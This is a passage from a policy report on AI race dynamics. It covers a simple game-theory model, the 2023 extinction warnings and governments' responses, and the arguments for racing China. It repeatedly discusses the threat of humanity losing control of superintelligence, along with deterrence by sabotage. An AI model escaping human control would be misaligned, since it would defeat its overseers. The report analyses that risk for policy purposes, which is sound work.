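Researchers have built several formal models of such races. Hatz describes one by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. The game below is a much simpler illustration made for this report, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

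Two governments each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each loses *C*. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the racer gains *W* and the other government loses *L*. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is *q*, and if they avoid it, each is equally likely to win.

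If the rival holds back, racing has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pC*, which is positive whenever *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *C*).

Now let *W* be 20, *L* be 60 and *C* be 100. Losing is then three times as bad as winning is good, which seems reasonable for governments that care mainly about their own survival. The threshold for racing alone is 20/120, or one in six.

If a lone racer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, its expected payoff is 90 per cent of 20 minus 10 per cent of 100, or 8. The expected payoff for the government that held back is 90 per cent of −60 minus 10 per cent of 100, or −64. If both race, suppose the danger rises to 15 per cent. When they avoid catastrophe, each has an equal chance of gaining 20 or losing 60, an average of −20. Each government's expected payoff is therefore 85 per cent of −20 minus 15 per cent of 100, or −32. The table shows these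 results and those for a more dangerous technology.

| Danger of catastrophe | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% with one racer, 15% with two | Hold back | 0 | −64 |
| | Race | 8 | −32 |
| 20% with one racer, 30% with two | Hold back | 0 | −68 |
| | Race | −4 | −44 |

At the lower level of danger, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get −32, although each would get 0 if neither raced.

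At the higher level, a government that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since racing alone would lower its payoff by 4. But if it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because −44 is better than −68. This is a trust dilemma, in which both governments want restraint but neither wants to be the only one holding back.

A little suspicion is enough to start a race here. At the higher level of danger, a government does better by racing if it thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that the other is racing. Its officials could fear the technology, prefer that nobody build it, and think the rival will probably hold back, yet still decide to go ahead.

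Greater fear alone does not necessarily end a race. Suppose everyone is convinced that superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whether one government races or two. A government whose rival is racing then gets a payoff of −92 if it races and −96 if it holds back. It has almost nothing left to win, but stopping would not make it safer, because the rival would run the same risk anyway.

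A government that drops out removes only the danger that its own racing adds, *q* − *p*. With these payoffs, it should drop out only if a second racer would more than halve the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If a lone racer has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the danger with two racers would have to exceed 60 per cent. A government in a race therefore most needs to know how much safer everyone would be if it stopped while its rival carried on, and a warning only that the technology is deadly leaves this out.

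Warnings about a danger to humanity can make restraint much sturdier while both sides are still holding back, even if they do little to stop a race under way. If the danger is 20 per cent with one racer and 30 per cent with two, a one in seven chance that its rival is racing is enough to tip a government into racing. If the figures are 50 and 60 per cent, the government should hold back unless it is about 77 per cent sure that its rival is racing.

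The game also makes Sears's phrase about fear of "the Other" outweighing fear of the common threat more precise. The national framing makes officials think that losing would be worse, which raises *L*, and that the rival is probably racing. A higher *L* makes joining a race much more attractive, although it does not increase the appeal of racing against a restrained rival. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, so that *L* is also 100, joining is better at any level of danger short of certain catastrophe.

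People have disagreed about that comparison before. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test setting fire to the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials who hold that view could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. By then, Schmidt was warning about the kind of race that many readers of his commission's report would have thought they were in.

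### When winning is itself dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the winner of a real race probably would not simply collect its prize, as the winner does in the game. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

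The first danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. They see three ways war might be avoided. The rival might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no reason to race it. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or the rival might think it could win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Tighter security could stop the rival from keeping up through spying, but that would give it more reason to attack.

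The second danger is losing control. Superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, since otherwise other countries would catch up. But fast improvement would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a system strong enough to defeat every army could also defeat its owner. A government that believes the prize is large should therefore also think catastrophe is more likely. In the game these are separate numbers, so someone could raise *W* while leaving *p* alone, but Katzke and Futerman argue that doing so is unjustified.

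The third danger is to the winner's own political system. A few people in a company or a security agency would control a force that the rest of the country could not resist, which would make a coup far easier. People who want the United States to race usually say they want to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rule, so a coup would defeat their purpose.

At the lower level of danger, a risk of a coup that cut the prize from 20 to 10 would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, because racing alone would be worth −1 instead of 8. This supports Katzke and Futerman's main conclusion, that governments which understood the dangers would prefer mutual restraint. The smaller prize removes the reason to start a race, but a government that fears losing to a rival already racing would still join in, because holding back is worth −64 and joining is worth about −36.

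Katzke and Futerman accept that both outcomes are possible in a trust dilemma, but they make trust look rather easy. In their example, each government gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A government with those payoffs should hold back unless it is about 89 per cent sure the other is racing. The threshold is this high because Katzke and Futerman rate being left behind as hardly worse than racing together. Someone who thinks a race would nearly always end in ruin might agree, but officials who expect to survive a race and dread losing it would not.

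Katzke and Futerman also reply to Sears, who thought it inconsistent for a state that puts its own survival first to tolerate a threat to all humanity. They argue that a state may believe that dealing with the common threat would expose it to a more likely national one. In their example, Washington thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington does not. If Washington considers losing control and a Chinese victory equally bad, it will build superintelligence.

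This is a good answer, and it suggests a remedy. The decision depends on the 20 per cent chance of a successful Chinese project. If inspections could cut that chance to 5 per cent, Washington would be safer holding back, even if it cared no more about humanity than before. Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That seems too optimistic, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public and train both kinds of system on similar chips.

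*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) agrees that a race would be dangerous, but treats an attack by a rival trying to prevent its defeat as less certain. Officials who consider superintelligence a fantasy won't bomb a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless computing. They might if that country's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. War could also start by accident. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and enter a crisis overconfident.

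The paper also doubts that China is racing to superintelligence. It finds none of the secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear programmes, but warns that Beijing may feel compelled to join if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. If a government will race, as in the game, once it sees more than a one in seven chance that its rival is racing, a few speeches about winning could be enough to draw Beijing in.

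Its most practical proposal is to share research on how to keep AI under control, even with a rival, since no government benefits when another loses control of its AI. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, during the Cold War. In a race that has already started, cutting the danger from the higher level to the lower one improves each side's result from −44 to −32.

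The benefit of safer technology is less clear before a race begins. Two governments that trusted each other would hold back at the higher level of danger, but at the lower level each would be tempted to race, and they could end up at −32 instead of 0. Safer technology would then have made them both worse off. This is a reason to combine shared research with an agreement on restraint. It is not a reason to keep the research secret, because a government that expects its rival to race anyway would still want the rival to do it safely.

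### What the game leaves out

Each government in the game decides once, but real governments and companies would take many steps and could stop after any of them. That might help, because they could learn from small accidents. But *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* warns that small risks add up, with both nuclear weapons and AI. Suppose a project needs ten steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and collects its prize of 20 only at the end. The risk of each step is below the one in six at which racing alone stops being worthwhile, but the chance of catastrophe over all ten is about 40 per cent.

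The game also assumes that Beijing and Washington agree on the danger. If they disagree, the more optimistic one may decide for both. Suppose one believes the lower figures in the table and the other believes the higher ones. The optimist races whatever the other does, and the pessimist then joins, though it would have held back if it could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome because anyone can act alone. More actors make the problem worse, and the paper cites a 2020 study that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence (AI at about the human level across most tasks) in 37 countries.

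The game also treats a country and the people who run it as a single player. A president or a company's chief executive might personally gain a great deal from a victory that ended their country's democracy, and they might also want the prestige. Hatz mentions Barnhart's work on how prestige drove the race to the Moon, which gave the winner little it could use against the loser. Leaders with such motives could race even when restraint would serve their country better.

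Finally, the game assumes that the probability of catastrophe is known. In 2022 no great power had a serious official estimate of it, and few leaders had any reason to think they needed one. That began to change in 2023, when leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

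## The warnings of 2023 and how they were received

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Officials who had thought of superintelligence as science fiction could now talk to a machine, and prominent people were soon warning them about its successors. An open letter made the warning in March 2023 and a declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, repeated it in November, but the demands that came with it shrank over those months.

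### Two open letters

The first letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. More than 31,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field. The signatories asked whether anyone should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

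The open letter was a complete securitizing move, with a threat, something to protect and an extraordinary measure. The measure was fairly narrow. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on sale. The signatories pointed out that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. But they described a race between laboratories and never mentioned China. They did not address what Beijing would do during the six-month pause, beyond a reference to "all key actors".

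In the second letter, a single sentence published on 30 May, the signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also lists the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities signed too, but no leader of Meta did.

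No earlier warning about AI had come from people with this much authority. But the three company heads were building the technology and planned to continue, so an official could reasonably wonder how seriously they meant it. They might have believed that their rivals would go ahead anyway, or that the danger was still far off, but the warning was only one sentence long and had no room for an explanation.

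The statement deliberately named a priority without proposing any measures. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says the aim was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* says the hope was to bring the subject into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise without seeming extreme. The statement's brevity probably made the coalition possible, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the call for a pause.

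Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as macrosecuritization, partly because its signatories listed AI alongside dangers that have justified exceptional action before. That seems generous, because Sears's definition requires a speaker to offer survival through extraordinary measures, and the signatories offered none. The comparison with nuclear war does not imply any either, since governments have treated nuclear war as a priority for decades while keeping the weapons. Readers could take the comparison as a case for either arms control or a strong deterrent.

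### The Security Council in July

Britain called the UN Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023, while it held the Council's presidency. It had also called the Council's first debate on climate change, in 2007. Security Council Report describes the 2023 meeting as part of a wider British campaign to draw attention to AI. The record of the *9381st meeting* (2023), held on 18 July, is the best evidence of how governments reacted to the warning, because 15 of them had to respond to it on the same morning.

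António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that failing to act would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations. He welcomed calls for a new UN body, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. His more specific requests were for a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that work without human control, and an agreement that people would always control nuclear weapons.

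Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further than anyone else. He thought that existing systems had no real understanding, but that both near-term and long-term AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". He said that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. He asked the Council to consider a working group on the problem.

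Jack Clark, speaking for Anthropic, did not mention extinction, although the company's chief executive had signed the extinction statement seven weeks earlier. He talked about misuse and unpredictable behaviour, said that governments could not leave AI to private companies, and asked them to learn how to test it. He said that any approach that began with "grand policy ideas" and no way of measuring AI systems would fail. This was sensible advice, but it did not ask the governments in the room for anything extraordinary.

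China's delegate, Zhang Jun, had warned the Council against the "securitization of climate issues" in 2021, but he was much more receptive on AI. He wanted to prevent risks beyond human control and ensure that humankind has "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". In the same speech he accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructing other countries' progress. He was almost certainly referring to the American export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. He also wanted each country to govern AI in line with its own conditions. He used both the humanity framing and the national framing, and did not say which should take priority.

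The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, but did not mention extinction or loss of control. He invited other countries to endorse an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. His remark that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people" was probably aimed at Beijing, though he named nobody.

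Speaking for Russia, Dmitry Polyanskiy rejected the premise, calling attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial". He read out an AI system's answer to the question, which listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats, and told the Council that AI agreed with him. He expected experts to need years to identify the risks. He opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, and said that the main source of danger was AI's unscrupulous champions in the West.

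Governments of poorer countries took the warning more seriously than Russia did, but they wanted other things as well. Mozambique's delegate said that if "credible evidence" emerged of an existential risk, governments should negotiate a treaty to monitor AI. Ghana's delegate came closest to Sears's argument. He recalled that atomic weapons had only led other states to cancel out the advantage, and asked governments to restrain "individual national ambitions for combative dominance". Ecuador's delegate wanted a legally binding framework and asked how to ensure that AI would serve people "rather than destroy us". Mozambique's delegate also pointed to the unequal distribution of computing power, electricity and skills, and wanted advanced countries to share their knowledge.

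Brazil objected to concentrating the discussion in the Security Council. Its delegate thought that AI's peaceful uses would matter most, and asked colleagues "not to overly securitize the topic." He preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Ghana agreed that the whole membership should write the rules. Developing countries had made the same complaint about climate change in 2007, and they can object to the venue whether or not they believe the warning.

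### Washington, Brussels and London

Altman had testified before Congress on 16 May, at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). According to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*, he proposed a new agency to license the development of large models, along with independent audits and tests. The night before, he had reportedly impressed about 60 lawmakers at a private dinner. A licensing agency would have been a much stronger measure than anything in the extinction statement he signed two weeks later.

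The senators liked Altman but did not take up the pause. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, told the hearing that there was no institution to enforce a pause and that "nobody's pausing" (CBS News, *Father of ChatGPT*). Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules like those European lawmakers were writing. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a later hearing, spoke there of an urgency that "demands action" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*), but Congress never created the agency.

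Rivalry with China was already part of the argument. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* notes that Altman and Eric Schmidt had both warned Congress that regulation could slow American companies and benefit China. Congress was hearing about the dangers of AI and of losing ground to China, sometimes from the same person. But Booker's objection to a pause was about enforcement, and companies were investing billions whatever China did. Hardly anyone in Congress seems to have considered a pause seriously enough for China to be the deciding objection.

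President Biden acted without Congress. In July seven large companies agreed to voluntary rules on safety, security and trust. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training methods and the models' safety test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded the language of this order and compared it with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. Regulation accounted for about 20 per cent of the coded passages in the order and 3 per cent in the commission's report, while militarization accounted for under 2 per cent and nearly 11 per cent respectively. Despite these differences, they read the order as still protecting national security.

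They also argue that such reporting duties fit within normal politics, since drug makers and airlines have long had similar ones. The strongest counterargument is that Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. That was an unusual legal basis for an ordinary requirement. No company had to delay or change a model because of the rule.

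The gap between the warning and the response was wider still in Brussels. In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in full. She then asked the Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, two years before the statement. She proposed an international panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate science, and said that companies would follow the Act's principles voluntarily before it took effect. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to start-ups so that they could train their own models, which a politician who felt bound by a warning of extinction would hardly have done.

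The British government was the most receptive audience. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited other leaders to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They included the United States, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not Russia.

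The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through misuse or because people failed to control them. They did not mention extinction. They promised to study the risks together and to develop policies at home, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They also said that regulation should be proportionate and favour innovation. Even so, few people would have predicted that the United States and China would sign the same description of the danger a little over a year after the chip controls.

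The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that in the harder discussions on the second day, a number of countries and companies agreed that governments would help test new models before release. China was not one of those countries. Participants also raised stronger measures, including a rule that developers must prove a model safe before they deploy it, government tests during training, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure, but they put all of these off to later summits. The first, though too ambitious for Bletchley, is roughly what governments already require of anyone who sells a new medicine.

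Much of the warning came from AI companies, which were also among those being warned. Seven of them, including Meta, published their safety policies before the summit, and those that attended agreed to support independent testing of their next models. These commitments to test and disclose did not require the companies to slow development, and none of them publicly accepted the pause.

### The objection that the warning was a distraction

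Some scholars thought governments were giving the warnings too much attention. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports the criticism that talk of runaway AI draws money and attention away from present harms, such as the market power of the largest technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

They argue that the narrative of catastrophe was already shaping policy and creating political lock-in. Their evidence includes von der Leyen's speech, Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. The bill would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm.

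These examples show that people who feared catastrophe had gained access to officials, but they are much weaker evidence of results. Von der Leyen's main proposal predated the statement she quoted, and California's governor vetoed the bill. The examples also include the ties between JD Vance, now the US vice president, and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, presented as a way the catastrophe agenda reached the centre of American policy. This is a strange example, because Andreessen had published an essay in June 2023 dismissing fears that AI would kill everyone.

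Bareis and colleagues found 233 entries in two databases of scholarly literature, narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and read these for unstated assumptions. Many of the papers gave probabilities or dates for the arrival of dangerous AI, but almost none dealt with the chips, investment and politics on which it would depend. Bareis and colleagues conclude that such futures are more like "wishful worries" than dangers policymakers must put first. This is a fair criticism of a good deal of that literature. But a review of academic papers cannot show what persuaded officials, and much of the argument about extinction has taken place outside the journals they searched.

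The official texts of 2023 give only limited support to the charge that warnings of extinction distracted from present harms. The governments at Bletchley wrote about bias, privacy and deceptive content before they came to frontier models, and the chair's summary records that participants wanted current harms addressed with the same urgency. Present harms stayed on the agenda, at least on paper. But addressing both together worked against the people warning of extinction, because a securitizing move depends on putting one danger ahead of everything else, and officials had added extinction to a long list of concerns.

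### What followed

By the end of 2023, Britain, the European Commission and China had all publicly accepted at least part of the warning, and the United States had signed the Bletchley text. For a government, acting on the warning rather than just repeating it meant making a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made. Britain spent significant money and diplomatic effort, but no government had stopped or delayed a model because it might endanger humanity.

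Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that AI would probably have to be securitized before a state could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. Governments adopted nothing close to that level of control in response to the warnings.

| Measure | What it involved | What became of it by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments by seven American companies | Testing and better security, with no penalty for failure | Mostly still voluntary, though a California law of 2025 makes large developers publish safety plans |
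| US executive order | Reports on the training and testing of the largest models | Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| British and American AI safety institutes | Government tests, with the companies' cooperation | Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025 and dropped the word "safety" |
| Scientific report under Bengio | A shared account of what AI can do and what the risks are | His group published full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
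| International summits | Discussion and joint statements | Leaders met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with more attention to economic opportunity |
| UN advisory board | Options for governing AI worldwide | The General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025 |

These measures had some value because the institutes gave governments staff who could test models. Governments need that ability to regulate models well, as Clark had told the Security Council. As a response to a risk of extinction, however, the measures only prepared for a decision that nobody had yet made.

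Washington had imposed chip controls that made American companies give up sales in one of their largest markets in order to hold China back, and it tightened them in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The controls were much closer to an extraordinary measure than anything in the table, and Washington justified them on national grounds. Sears's theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive, because controls on exports to a rival were a familiar tool with a clear target, while the people who warned of extinction had mostly not told governments what to do.

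## How warnings about AI became arguments for winning the race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the American government to make sure the United States built superintelligence before China did. He had recently worked at OpenAI on controlling AI more capable than people. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, he wrote that nobody yet knew how to control such systems reliably and that "failure could easily be catastrophic". He also called superintelligence the country's "most important national defense project" (quoted in Axios, 2024).

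Co-optation means using a warning about danger to humanity as a reason for one nation to win the race. In displacement, officials argue for winning and leave the danger out. People who co-opt a warning still believe it, so new evidence about the danger might change their policy, whereas officials who have displaced it would first need convincing that the danger exists.

### The steps of the argument

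Aschenbrenner makes the case most fully in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence is probably only years away, and its makers could lose control of it.
2. Whoever has it first will dominate everyone else.
3. The rival would use it as a tyrant, or would be careless in building it.
4. No treaty could hold both sides back.
5. A country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down for safety.
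6. The democracies must therefore get there first, and by a wide margin.

In the argument for winning the race, only the danger of losing control comes directly from the warnings of 2023. The idea that the winner would dominate is older and appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some people who feared the technology had therefore supplied that idea themselves, although the signatories of the 2023 letters did not use it. Aschenbrenner added the rest of the argument.

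Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a lead in superintelligence would bring military dominance. An American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, and lost 292 people against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks superintelligence could do that much military research in a few years. He expects the leader could find and destroy even a rival's nuclear submarines. But the coalition had spent those decades manufacturing its weapons and training people to use them, and a country that is ahead in AI models still has to do both. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why such arguments leave out factories, energy, minerals and alliances. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* disputes the idea of a finish line, and compares the contest to a marathon in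 which countries compete to spread AI through their economies.

The fear of tyranny is easier to defend. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he points to its treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong. He adds that a dictator with robot soldiers would never have to worry about a coup or an uprising. The claim that Beijing would be careless has much less support. Aschenbrenner himself mentions that the Party might see AI as a threat to its rule and hold it back with regulation, which would make China more cautious than the United States, but he doesn't want to count on that.

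The argument depends most on the claim that no treaty could work. Without that claim, the danger and the potential gains are just as good a reason for both governments to accept inspections. Aschenbrenner calls a treaty "fanciful", arguing that any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign one would also understand what it could gain by cheating. In a note he contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build a few more would have changed little. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a secret programme could determine the outcome.

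This is a strong argument if cheating would be hard to detect. But Aschenbrenner also expects the largest training runs to need about 100 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of the electricity the United States generates, which nobody could hide. A smaller secret project might still succeed if researchers found much more efficient methods. He asks how well climate treaties have worked, and considers climate the easier problem, although it involves far more actors.

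By September 2026, according to Bauschard, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a signatory of the 2023 extinction statement, had warned in a single essay that AI might escape human control and that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that Washington would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

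### Officials who left the danger out

The proposal most like Aschenbrenner's came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, all 12 members backed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence and acquire it. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and they wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a factory's queue. Although these measures would have been extraordinary, the recommendation, the first of 32, mentions no danger from AI.

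The commission's case about China was thin too. The full report is nearly 800 pages long but mentions artificial general intelligence only a few times, always where the commission recommends racing to it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards it, but the report contains no evidence of that. The commission did receive classified briefings, so its members may have known more than they published. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of them the following February, it found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI companies.

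A week later JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke in Paris at a successor to the Bletchley summit. According to The Spectator's transcript, he said that his subject was the opportunity in AI, and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit. The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He still spoke of tyrannical rivals. According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and promised to stop them. This is the plainest form of displacement, since Vance mentioned the warning only to dismiss it.

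The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", is a less complete case because it never presents AI as a threat to humanity. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", which it compares to the space race. But it also admits that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes research on understanding and controlling AI. It justifies this research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence.

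The White House also wanted officials to test the most powerful models for help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, because it thought American models offered a preview of what adversaries would soon have. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and this would be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. People who fear that AI threatens all humanity would want most of these measures too. The White House also proposed checking the location of advanced chips to keep them out of China, and inspectors could use the same technology to verify a treaty.

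### Strategies that keep both aims

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is harder to classify. Hendrycks runs the group behind the extinction statement, Schmidt led the 2021 commission, and Wang ran a company that supplied data to AI developers. They argue that a race for dominance endangers every state, because a government would threaten everyone if it lost control of its AI and would threaten its rivals' survival if it kept control.

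"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a system modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each great power would be able to sabotage the others' projects, covertly at first and by attacking data centres if necessary, so none would dare to pursue superintelligence alone. As Hatz notes, the paper combines this with making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors.

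Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI as a danger both to humanity and to national security, but most of their remedy comes from the national security framing. The central part of their plan would restrain everyone if it worked, and they do not tell the United States to win a race to superintelligence, so the plan is not co-optation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique, points out that great powers which feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The plan's threat of sabotage works only if governments can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, and a mistake could start the war they were trying to prevent.

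A 2026 strategy from RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the military, aims both to secure American advantage and to "ensure humanity's survival with agency" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). These aims could easily conflict, since the agreement that best protected humanity might require the United States to give up its lead.

RAND recommends putting off the choice of strategy and funding safety research, ways to verify agreements, and crisis plans now, an approach it calls "Freedom of Action". According to Clark, RAND compares seven broad strategies, including American dominance, developing superintelligence jointly with China, and a verified global halt. Under another, the United States would stop its own most advanced work and destroy foreign programmes if it had to. The bleakest would set up hardened settlements so that some people survive. RAND thinks the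 choice depends on five unknowns, including how close the danger is, whether governments can restrain AI together, and whether one country could gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner had given confident answers to all three in 2024. RAND is more honest about the evidence, but a government that keeps every option open may look to its rival like one preparing to race.

Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), oppose the race for purely national reasons. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will keep a lasting advantage, is itself a serious risk to American security. They want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's breakthrough, so that it has less reason to panic about coming second. This complicates Sears's argument, because Frelinger and Mueller use the national framing throughout and still oppose racing.

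The military literature also has clearer cases of warnings about AI being used to argue for winning the race. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that the Free World could use both to win the race and to avert the existential risks any winner would face.

### Futerman's criticism

Gideon Futerman, later a co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, replied to Aschenbrenner's essays in *Against Aschenbrenner* soon after they appeared. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in them and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the risk AI poses to humanity, while three described an "existential race" with China. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner had treated the United States as what needed protection and China as the threat, a pattern Sears had linked to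 failure.

Aschenbrenner's proposals are better evidence of his priorities than word counts, since a writer can discuss extinction at length without using the word "humanity". He clearly believed that losing control of AI was a danger, and gave the problem a whole chapter, but he clearly ranked it below the danger from China. He would slow down only from a position of strength, and he dismissed a pause in a few words. He wrote that the scenario that most kept him awake was China stealing an automated AI researcher just before AI began to improve itself rapidly.

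More importantly, Futerman claims that essays like these help create the race they describe. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, superintelligence would be so expensive that perhaps only a government convinced its survival was at stake would pay for it. Convincing a government of that would therefore be a way to start the race. Futerman added that a state can believe it is in a race even when it has no real competitor.

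The point about cost looks weak now. Aschenbrenner also expected big technology companies to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars each, as Axios noted, and they have since gone a long way towards doing so without a Manhattan Project. The point about rivals has held up better. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership recognised the importance of artificial general intelligence, so by his own account China was not yet racing in 2024. An American who announces that the United States will soon be able to disarm any nuclear power gives Beijing a good reason to take the technology seriously. However, nobody has shown that such writing changed Chinese leaders' plans, and the chip controls had already given them cause for alarm.

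### The case for leading

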